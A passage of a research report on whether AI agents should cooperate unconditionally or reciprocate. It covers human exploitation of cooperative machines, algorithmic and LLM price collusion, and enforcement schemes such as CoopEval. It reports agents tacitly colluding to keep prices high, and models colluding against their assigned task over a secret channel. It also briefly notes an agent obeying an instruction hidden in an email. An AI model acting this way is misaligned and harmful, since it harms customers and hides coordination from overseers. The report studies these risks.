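The average number of defections per game can mislead on its own. If 90 games out of 100 recover after one defection and the other ten have 21 defections each, the average is 3, although no game has 3 defections. The share of games that never recover matters more, but estimating it takes many games. Even if all 100 games recover, the true share that never recover could still be as high as 3%.

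Two controls help to explain a high count. The first replaces the agent's move with a defection against a partner that has always cooperated. If the agent then keeps defecting, it can't be holding a grudge, because the partner has never wronged it. It is more likely to be greedy or repeating itself. In the second control, the partner cooperates for two rounds after its lapse whatever the agent does, and then copies the agent's last move. Once the copying starts, an agent that keeps defecting earns 1 point a round when it could soon earn 3 by returning to cooperation, so greed doesn't explain its choice.

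To look for spite, the test can end with a decision that the agent is told is the last, in which it may give up 6 points to make the partner lose 30. Offering the same choice against a new partner that has done nothing would show whether any hostility is limited to the offender. The test should compare the model before and after reciprocity training, and include versions trained on their own payoff and on the summed reward, with several training runs of each version. If only the reciprocal version takes longer to resume cooperating or becomes more willing to give up points to harm a partner, reciprocity training is the likely cause.

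## How do people respond to a machine that always cooperates?

Many agents will deal with people as well as with other agents. In the component pool, B's orders might come from a purchasing manager who knows that A never pads an order. Whether the manager starts padding B's orders depends partly on whether people treat a cooperative machine as fairly as they would a cooperative person.

### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

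In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments with about 2,000 participants in the United States. Each participant played one game once, for money, and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The researchers set the AI agents to cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other games in the table, both players choose at the same time. In Chicken, two defectors both get nothing, so a player who expects defection does better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperator lowers the defector's own payoff from 100 to 50.

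| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people, but cooperated less with machines when they could profit by defecting against a cooperator. The drop from 75% cooperation with people to 34% with machines is far too large to attribute to chance. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker evidence, because they were significant in one-sided tests but would narrowly miss the 5% threshold in two-sided tests. In Stag Hunt, a player could outscore a cooperative machine only by giving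 up 50 points. Few did, so a desire to outscore machines probably doesn't explain the results in the other games.

In the last experiment, the partner had already taken a risk for the participant's benefit, with nothing extra to gain. The participant could then split the winnings equally or take everything. When the partner was a machine, 22% split the winnings, compared with 43% when it was a person. Those who took everything from a machine also felt less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

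This behaviour lowered the scores of machines that cooperated. A machine that moved first in the Trust game and cooperated would average about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have had by ending the game. A person who did the same would average about 53.

### Why a better reputation may not help

A person who distrusts a machine defects to avoid being left with nothing, so evidence that the machine cooperates should reassure them. A person who already expects the machine to cooperate and defects anyway is exploiting it, and more evidence of cooperation only makes defecting look safer.

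In the counts that Karpus and colleagues published for the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with machines than with other people, and nearly all of the gap came from participants who expected their partner to cooperate. Among these participants, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with a machine. Among those who expected their partner to defect, 17% cooperated with a person and 16% with a machine.

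If people knew that an agent always cooperated, they would no longer distrust it, but some would still exploit it, so overall cooperation could rise or fall. Almost half of the participants didn't expect the machine to cooperate. If being sure of its cooperation made them act like those who did expect it, cooperation with machines would rise from 36% to 54%. But the participants who didn't expect it may be less cooperative people. In the Trust game, the second players already knew that the machine had cooperated, and two thirds of them exploited it.

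In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, expects people to use a robot for their own ends once they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". The experiments didn't test this directly, since the machines cooperated only as often as people do and the researchers told most participants that the AI was being developed to reason as people do. The machines also couldn't retaliate after a participant's final choice, so the results measure how people act when exploiting a machine has no consequences, and a reciprocal agent would have fared no better.

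### Where the gap changes or disappears

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan. They had predicted exploitation there too, but found no clear sign of it. Second players in the Trust game cooperated 56% of the time with machines and 66% of the time with people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 42% and 41%. People who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since people began talking to chatbots every day.

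*Exploiting the machine*, a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern when people played both single prisoner's dilemmas and repeated ones of known length. In the single games, people cooperated equally with humans and artificial agents. In the repeated games, they cooperated less with the agents and were more likely to defect while expecting the agent to cooperate, even though the agent acted for a human, as A acts for its firm.

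Some participants may exploit a machine because they think nobody loses by it, so who bears the machine's losses could matter a great deal. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in what happens to a machine's earnings and what participants learn about them. In four of the experiments in *Algorithm exploitation*, half of the participants heard that the machine earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. A named person might get better treatment, though, because an institution is a rather abstract victim.

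### Language models as partners

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of unconditional cooperation by a language model. In the study, 1,152 students in China played ten prisoner's dilemmas, exchanging messages with a new partner before each one. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. "Cooperative" agents sought the best joint outcome, much as summed-reward training does. "Selfish" agents sought their own gain, and "fair" agents balanced the two, with slightly more weight on their own gain.

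The cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Students rated them as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, yet cooperated with them significantly less than with other students. Students cooperated even less with the selfish agents. Only the fair agents, which usually cooperated but sometimes broke an agreement, received as much cooperation as human partners did.

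The main results were the same when students didn't know whether their partner was a machine, so the cooperative agents probably did worse partly because of how they behaved, and not only because of prejudice against machines. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to a partner that is willing to cooperate but also ready to stop. They also found that human cooperation was highest when agents occasionally broke promises, but this is a correlation across personas whose messages also differed, so it doesn't justify training agents to break promises.

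Longer relationships give a reciprocal machine time to respond. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 0.8. Most played against GPT-5.2, whose moves most resembled tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used (37, 30, 17 and 0), cooperating becomes the best reply to tit-for-tat at a continuation probability of 0.35, well below 0.8.

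Without any chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one free-form conversation before each game and 85% with a conversation before every round. People who chatted before every round with another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, although this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. When cooperation broke down, the human nearly always defected first.

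So people don't always treat machines worse than they treat other people. But the experiment had no unconditional agent, so it can't show how much of the cooperation depended on the model's readiness to retaliate. It also had no pairs of people playing without chat, so people could still be more reluctant to cooperate with machines when the two sides can't talk. An ordering system that accepts only numbers is closer to that case.

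### Machines in a group

With more than two players, a machine's cooperation benefits everybody in the group, including those who contribute nothing. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates this with groups of five playing a public-goods game. Each player may put 1 point into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all five, so a player gets back r/5 of its own contribution. When r is between 1 and 5, contributing lowers a player's own payoff, but everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does.

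Each simulated person had a fixed chance of contributing, and those who scored well left more descendants over 10,000 generations. Some of each player's four neighbours were replaced by machines that followed one of three policies. The table shows what a player earns when all four neighbours are machines and r is 3.

| Policy | Player contributes | Player keeps its point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines must always contribute | 2 | 2.4 |
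| Player decides, and has them contribute | 2 | 2.4 |
| Machines mimic the player | 2 | 0 |

Compulsory cooperation gives the player 2.4 points whether or not it contributes, so contributing still lowers its payoff by 0.4 points. In the simulations, the machines raised the overall rate of cooperation only in proportion to their number, and people's behaviour did not change.

When players controlled the machines, they made them contribute but kept their own points. Each machine's contribution came out of its own points, so the player lost nothing by it. Hintze and Adami compare these players to a driver who could program other people's cars to give way at a junction.

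Mimicry changes the player's incentive because its choice now also determines what others do. If a share ρ of its k neighbours are mimics, a player that contributes brings ρk further contributions with it and gets back r/(k + 1) of each one. Contributing pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

In a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if one of the four neighbours is a mimic, to 1.67 if two are, and to 1 if all four are. The simulations matched the formula that gives these thresholds.

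The mimics have an advantage over real agents because they copy the player's move in the same round without error, while a real agent usually sees a move only afterwards. They also copy a single player, so the model can't be used to work out what an agent should do when only some people in its group contribute. And the simulated people care only about their own scores, whereas many laboratory participants cooperated when defecting would have earned them more.

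### When people copy machines

Hintze and Adami's players learn only from other players. If people also copy machines, an unconditional cooperator can influence them by example. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models this copying in single prisoner's dilemmas, where a cooperator gives up c and the partner gains b. "Samaritan" machines always cooperate, while "discriminatory" machines cooperate only with people who cooperate. The model assumes that discriminatory machines recognise these people perfectly.

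From time to time, a person compares payoffs with another member of the population and may copy that member's move. A parameter β sets how much the difference in payoffs affects this decision. If the other member earns 1 point less, the person copies the move 48% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time when β is 5.

Suppose a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b. Samaritan machines always cooperate, so they help defectors as much as cooperators, and defecting still earns c more than cooperating. They influence people by giving defectors more cooperators to copy. Discriminatory machines always make the same move as the person they meet, so that person has no different move to copy, but these machines reward only cooperators. Cooperating earns more than defecting once discriminatory machines make up more than c/b of the population.

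In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the model's equations imply that everyone ends up cooperating once Samaritans make up more than 1 − e^(−βc) of the population. The table compares the two thresholds when c is 1 and b is 2.

| β | Samaritan machines needed | Discriminatory machines needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Samaritans can also do better when there are too few machines of either kind to get everyone to cooperate. When β is 1 and machines make up 30% of the population, about a quarter of people cooperate if the machines are Samaritans, and none do if they are discriminatory. Booker and colleagues' calculations for populations with 100 people show the same broad pattern, with Samaritans ahead when β is low and discriminatory machines ahead when it is high.

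They describe a society with a low β as slow-moving and wary of change. That reading is doubtful, because people with a low β copy others readily and hardly care whether those others are doing well. A society that resisted change would copy less often, which in this model would mainly make behavior change more slowly.

The case for Samaritans therefore depends on people imitating a machine even when its behaviour earns less than their own. Wang and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence of this. Students who played with the cooperative agents disagreed about whether other students would cooperate, while those who played with the fair agents expected the most cooperation from others.

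## Can cooperation between AI agents harm people outside the game?

Cooperating in a game means making the move that helps the other players, and the payoff table leaves out everyone else. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two prisoners cooperate by refusing to confess, which is good for them, but the victims of their crime would presumably prefer them to defect. Leaving out people outside the game does little harm in the component pool, because giving honest order figures cheats nobody. But suppose A's and B's firms also sell competing products to the same customers, and their agents set the prices.

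### Two sellers and their customers

Each firm spends $4 to make a unit, and each agent can charge $10 or $8. Every week, 100 customers would pay up to $12 for a unit, and another 20 would pay up to $9. They buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are the same. A customer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
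| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $10 | $300 | $300 | $200 | $800 |
| A charges $10, B charges $8 | $0 | $480 | $420 | $900 |
| Both charge $8 | $240 | $240 | $420 | $900 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which $10 is the cooperative price. If both charge $10 instead of $8, they earn $120 more a week and their customers lose $220. The $100 difference is lost because 20 people go without a product that they value at $5 more than it costs to make.

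Reciprocity can hold the price at $10 without any agreement. Suppose A plays tit-for-tat, and B cuts its price for one week and then goes back to $10 for good. The cut gains B $180. The next week A charges $8 while B is back at $10, so B sells nothing and loses $300. After that, both charge $10 again. With these payoffs, cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat once the continuation probability reaches 0.75, which means an average of four weeks of competition. Each agent only has to see the other's prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to.

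Forgiveness helps the players but hurts the customers here. Suppose each agent sets the wrong price by accident 1% of the time. If two agents each forgive a quarter of price cuts, the most they can forgive under these payoffs without rewarding a defector, both will charge $10 in about 93% of weeks in the long run. Two strict tit-for-tat agents will both charge $10 in 25% of weeks, and two grim-trigger agents almost never will.

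### Learning algorithms that punish price cuts

Programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices using Q-learning. Each seller kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' prices in the previous period. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random.

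Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms chose from 15 prices spanning slightly more than that range. They started with no information about the market and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and each session generally continued until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

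The sellers ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing firms, depending on the learning settings. Among sessions where both settled on the same constant price, the most common price was 1.78. Under the study's demand formula, about 6% of potential customers buy from neither firm at the competitive price, compared with 17% at 1.78.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. When the forced cut was from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the seller that had made the cut dropped to nearly the same price. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods.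 If prices had merely been drifting back to their usual level, they would not have first fallen so far below the forced price. The punishment made more than 95% of such cuts unprofitable, typically lowering the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

Two further tests support this reading. Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish, priced almost competitively. Algorithms that gave little weight to future profit also lost most of their extra profit.

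The researchers never saw grim trigger. They explain that sellers experimenting with random prices would soon have set off permanent punishment, so only strategies that restart cooperation could keep prices high. A developer might want to give a reciprocal agent this kind of accidental practice in forgiveness, but here it taught the sellers to restore a price that hurt their customers.

At the middle of the range of settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Much of what the sellers learned was specific to one rival. When the researchers paired them with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopolist's to about 20%, but it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

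### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its competitor was a machine.

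The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The first told the agent again not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and told it that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

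The agents' notes suggest one reason. Some notes warned against starting a price war, and these warnings were more common under the first instructions. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038, so the erasure alone can't explain the rise.

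The retaliation was mild. Under the first instructions, a rival's price fell by about 1 cent after a one-period cut of 10 cents, and by about 2 cents in total before the effect faded. If both sellers were charging 1.80, that response would cancel only around 30% of the profit from a small cut. The average may hide occasional harsh responses, but the agents may also have overestimated how hard a rival would retaliate. When an agent with the first instructions played against one with the second, the agent with the second charged less and earned more.

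Economists disagree about what counts as collusion, though the definition doesn't change what customers pay. Calvano and colleagues reserve the term for high prices backed by rewards and punishments, while Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party", which might not cover sellers that only watch each other's public prices.

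### Would unconditional cooperation be safer?

If A cooperated unconditionally, it would charge $10 every week and never punish a seller that charged less. B could take the whole market at $8, which would give every customer the lower price but leave A's firm with no sales. A new firm could also enter with a low price without facing retaliation. Customers therefore do better if A is an unconditional cooperator than if it is a reciprocator, when its competitor is self-interested.

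This protection disappears when B cooperates too. Two unconditional cooperators both charge $10 in 98% of weeks even with a 1% error rate, more often than any pair of reciprocal agents described above. Training on summed reward would teach them to charge the high price, because the sellers together earn $600 at that price and $480 otherwise.

Prices can also stay high without any threat. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that take pricing advice from the same language model, which has a built-in leaning towards high prices and is retrained over time. The market ends up competitive if the model's outputs follow that leaning only loosely, but collusion can develop above a critical level of consistency. Firms usually want consistent software, so collusion could remain a problem even if a developer removed all retaliation.

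An agent that cooperates with any partner will also cooperate with a harmful plan. Suppose B proposes that A's firm sell only in the north and B's only in the south, so that each can charge what it likes. An unconditional cooperator accepts, and it stays out of the south even after B starts selling in the north. A reciprocal agent would retaliate once B broke the deal, but it has no more reason than an unconditional cooperator to refuse it. Language models can arrive at such arrangements themselves. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them. Agents can also collude outside markets. *Colosseum* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested showed some tendency to collude against their group's assigned task when they had a secret channel.

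### Whose interests count, and what should an agent refuse?

Training for either target starts from a list of players that leaves out the customers. A developer could add the customers' gains to the summed reward. In the example, the total would then be $900 if either firm charged $8 and $800 if both charged $10, so the reward would favour the low price. But sales records don't show what the 20 missing customers would have paid, or even that they exist. Loyalty to the agent's own user doesn't help, because A's firm profits from the high price.

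The developer also has to decide which outsiders' losses matter. Even the component pool may lower the supplier's profit by getting its members a better price. If every outsider's loss were a reason to refuse, A could hardly bargain at all. The developer needs a reason why a joint discount is acceptable and a joint price rise is not, and neither reciprocity nor unconditional cooperation provides one.

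An agent should refuse some joint actions regardless of how its partner behaves. A developer can tell an agent to reject any proposal to fix prices or divide up customers, even from a partner that has always cooperated or that threatens to retaliate. But tacit collusion involves no proposal to reject. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the team's experiments.

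A ban on retaliation wouldn't solve the problem either. When A matches B's price cut, it punishes B, but it also competes, and customers benefit. Customers are hurt when the price returns to $10. To prevent that, the agent would have to stop keeping its price high to avoid retaliation. Removing Q-learning agents' memory of past prices nearly achieved this. Instructions seem less effective, since Fish and colleagues found that language models still priced above the competitive level when told to discount the future.

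Changing what the agent sees and how it sets prices may work better. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers of identical products. Agents that set one price per period after reading the full price history kept prices high against each other. Other agents read only a summary and drew their prices from a probability distribution that they chose every 25 periods. These agents moved towards competitive prices when playing against copies of themselves. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters most.

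Restricting what one seller can see may not be enough to prevent high prices. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that read the full history with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first set a high price, and the second learned to charge somewhat less, though still well above its costs. The restricted agent profited from the high price even though it couldn't foresee a price war.

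Tests of a single agent could easily miss such results. Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue more generally in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of agents can fail in ways that cannot be traced to any one member. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could test sellers' algorithms in a simulated copy of the market under investigation. A developer could do the same before release, pairing the agent with partners that cut prices, keep them high or propose a deal, and recording both what customers pay and what sellers earn.

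## Which target fits which situation, and what lies between the two?

When cooperation harms nobody outside the game, as in the component pool, the choice of target depends on who owns the other agent, how often the two agents will meet, how clearly each can see what the other did, and whose money is at stake.

### Copies of one model working for one owner

Suppose A's firm runs two copies of its purchasing agent, one for each of two factories, and both draw on the same stock. The firm bears both copies' losses, so it cares only about their combined payoff, and retaliation between them wastes its money. At a 1% error rate, two unconditional cooperators earn a combined 5.98 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn a combined 4.5 in the long run. Unconditional cooperation, which summed-reward training produces, is the better target here.

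The argument holds only when the agents have the same owner. A and B might also run on the same model, but they act for different firms, so it doesn't apply to them. An agent that cooperated with anything resembling itself would be easy to fool, so each copy needs some proof of whom the other works for. A copy can also go wrong, for instance by obeying an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The other copy should then report it to the firm, and training has to count that report as cooperation.

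### Strangers who meet once

If two agents meet for a single round and move at the same time, the two targets produce the same behaviour. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both open with cooperation and can differ only in later rounds. The developer still has to decide whether the agent should cooperate in that single round, since defecting earns any one user 1 or 2 points more.

A developer chooses for all its agents at once, though, and some of the strangers an agent meets will be the developer's other agents. Suppose a share s of an agent's partners have the same training and the rest always defect. Agents trained to cooperate earn 3s on average and agents trained to defect earn 1, so cooperation is better if s is above one third. If the rest always cooperate, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − 4s, so s has to be above one half. Few developers will have such a large share of a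 market, so for most of them this is a weak argument for training agents to cooperate.

Changing the structure of the encounter usually helps more. An agent that moves second can reciprocate even in a single encounter, as in Lu and colleagues' game. Two agents can also split a large exchange into small steps, which turns one encounter into a short repeated interaction, or sign a contract that a third party enforces.

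### Long relationships with noisy signals

Exploitation and runaway retaliation are both most damaging in long relationships, so the best-supported target there is reciprocity with some forgiveness, within the limit set by Nowak and Sigmund's formula.

The agent also has to decide what counts as a defection. Suppose B's honest monthly orders vary around its usual need with a standard deviation of 50 units. If A reacts only to orders more than 150 units above that need, it will wrongly accuse an honest B about once in 60 years. But B could then pad every order by 60 units and exceed the threshold in fewer than 4% of months.

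A running total reveals this padding, which adds up to 720 units over a year, while chance variation in the yearly total has a standard deviation of only about 173. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule uses such a total. An agent that ignores most single months but responds to the total can tolerate accidents without letting B pad its orders indefinitely.

### An agent spending its user's money

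When A forgives B's padding, A's firm bears the loss, whereas a person who forgives a debt gives up something of their own. Forgiveness can still be in the firm's interest, and the payoffs used throughout this report show roughly when.

Suppose B has just defected for the first time, the continuation probability is 0.9, and A normally plays tit-for-tat. If B also plays tit-for-tat and defected by accident, retaliating leads the two to take turns defecting, which is worth about 26.3 points to A's firm, while forgiving restores cooperation worth 30. If B is a constant defector, forgiving once loses the firm 1 point. Forgiving therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the defection was an accident is above about 21%. Below that, A would be giving away its firm's money and should have the firm's permission.

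A trainer could build this in as an allowance that lets the agent forgo up to a fixed amount with each partner and requires it to ask its user before forgoing more. The allowance should also cover retaliation, because leaving the pool for a month to punish B costs A's firm its discount.

The combined total is also least persuasive here as a reason for unconditional cooperation, because the user gains nothing from points that go to a defector. The user's interest limits what the agent may give away, but it doesn't justify cheating B.

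### Five rules between the two targets

A trainer can choose a rule between never retaliating and copying every defection. The table lists five such rules, each applied to agent A after agent B has padded an order.

| Target | What A does | What A's firm gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous reciprocity | Pads in return, except on a fixed share of occasions | Some free gains to a partner that always pads |
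| Capped retaliation | Pads by no more than B did, for one month, and only in the pool | Deterrence when padding is hard to detect |
| Refusing or leaving | Orders separately until B agrees to honest figures | The pool's discount in the meantime |
| Good faith with verification | Accepts B's small orders and asks for stock records with large ones | Time and the cost of checking |
| Leaving punishment to an institution | Keeps ordering honestly and reports B to an arbitrator | Any response where nobody enforces the rules |

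Generous reciprocity is difficult to implement in a language model because the share of defections it forgives depends on how the model's output is sampled. At nearly deterministic settings, a model trained to forgive one third of defections could forgive all of them or none. Supplying a random number with each decision would avoid this.

Capping retaliation rules out grudges. A trainer could subtract points for any harm beyond the cap, much as Tennant and colleagues subtracted points for betraying a cooperator. But the cap must allow enough punishment to deter defection. If A notices a defection with probability q and the game continues with probability δ, the partner's loss from retaliation must be at least 1/(qδ) times its gain from defecting, or about 2.2 times when q is one half and δ is 0.9. Under one round of tit-for-tat retaliation, the partner loses 3 points after gaining 2, which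 is only 1.5 times its gain, so a partner that can hide half of its defections would gain overall by defecting.

Leaving does no direct harm, and in a ten-firm pool it spares the honest members the shortages that padding would cause. How well it deters defection depends on what the partner can earn elsewhere. If B exploits A once for 5 points and then earns y a round without A, B does no better by defecting when δ is at least 2/(5 − y). That threshold is 1/2 when y is 1 and 2/3 when y is 2. If B can immediately find another cooperator and earn 3 a round, B gains by defecting at any δ below 1.

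Verification costs money, so it makes sense where the possible loss is large. A $100 check on an order that could cost the firm $2,000 pays for itself if the chance of padding is above 5%, even before counting its deterrent effect. Starting small also limits what a stranger can take. But if the first deal is worth $1,000 and each one after that is twice as large, the sixth is worth $32,000, and a patient cheat will wait for it, so good conduct in small deals shouldn't exempt a partner from checks on large ones. Checks also help create the shared, accurate record that contrite tit-for-tat needs to repair mistakes.

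### CoopEval: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Leaving punishment to an institution requires one that works for language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that care only about their own points. They used four games:

- The **prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
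- The **traveler's dilemma**, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to $2.
- A **trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns.
- A **public-goods game** for three players, in which contributing 1 point gives every player half a point.

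The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. Every combination of entrants played three times in each condition, which produced more than 50,000 decisions in all.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

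Under mediation, a player could hand its move to a mediator whose plan everybody knew in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With this report's payoffs, two players who delegate earn 3 each, while a player who defects against a lone delegator earns only 1, so delegating is both safe and profitable. Under contracts, players agreed on payments to each other that depended on their moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

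The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that score best. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Arrangement | All entrants equally common | After switching to better scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
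| None (a single round) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single games without any arrangement, all the entrants except GPT-4o consistently defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13, worse than if everybody had defected. The others scored between 0.09 and 0.14. Opening with cooperation among self-interested strangers therefore lowered the score of GPT-4o's side and mostly benefited the defectors.

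Contracts and mediation did best, although mediation's lead over repetition (0.70 ± 0.08 against 0.59 ± 0.14) is within the reported margins. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain full cooperation among rational players, provided repeated dealings are likely enough to continue. Universal defection also remains possible under all four. The difference in results is therefore not due to what the arrangements can achieve in principle.

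Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In a lasting pair, the victim of a defection can respond directly, but when partners change, a stranger has to respond on the victim's behalf, and other players may then mistake the stranger for a defector. The fuller record should help them tell justified punishment from unprovoked defection, but the models did worse with it. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no record, so a good record brought little reward. An agent that reciprocates well with one steady partner may not do so in a marketplace, and a developer should test it there separately.

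The near-perfect scores in the last column are encouraging because they suggest that choosing models by their results need not eliminate cooperation under these arrangements. But the simulation only changed how common the six entrants were, and did not train a new agent to look for loopholes in the contracts.

### What outside enforcement replaces

A contract can replace retaliation because it changes the payoffs within the round. Suppose the contract requires a player who defects against a cooperator to transfer t points to that cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5 − t instead of 3 for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns t instead of 1 for defecting. If t is above 2, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. An agent can then always cooperate safely, without remembering past rounds or threatening to retaliate.

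Enforcement doesn't have to be certain. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected payment, pt, must exceed 2. A payment of 5 points that the institution collects half the time is enough. An unconditional cooperator would then average 2.5 points a round against a constant defector, more than the 1 point that tit-for-tat gets by retaliating.

However, an agent can still be exploited through the terms of the agreement. In *CoopEval*'s contract games, the two Gemini entrants scored 1.06 and 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent that leaves punishment to an institution still has to bargain firmly over the terms it accepts.

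Someone also has to provide the resources for enforcement, so second-order free-riding can return. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), a research project outline from the Centre for Human Progress, points out that sanctions can uphold harmful norms as well as useful ones. A contract that penalizes sellers for cutting prices would enforce a cartel effectively, and Tewolde and colleagues urge caution with their methods for this reason.

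Institutions will still be unable to police many dealings, because some losses are too small to justify a claim, some misconduct is too hard to prove, and a cheat may return under another name. In a lasting relationship, the agent can use capped retaliation or leave. Against a stranger who won't be back, neither response recovers anything, so the agent's only real protection is to limit what it risks beforehand.

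### Warm and ruthless negotiators

An agent can be firm without being hostile, as a large competition among AI negotiators illustrates. Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for language-model agents, which then bargained with one another over purchases, leases and job offers. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to the announcement of the *PNAS* paper (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Agents with warm instructions consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

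One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it made few deals and struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached agreements, did well for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of these negotiations, explains where the advantage came from. Warm agents reached more deals but gained less from each one. They can still come out ahead overall. For example, if a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each and a ruthless one closes half for 70, the warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the ruthless one 35. Dominant agents gained more from the deals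 they closed, but the total value for both sides was lower.

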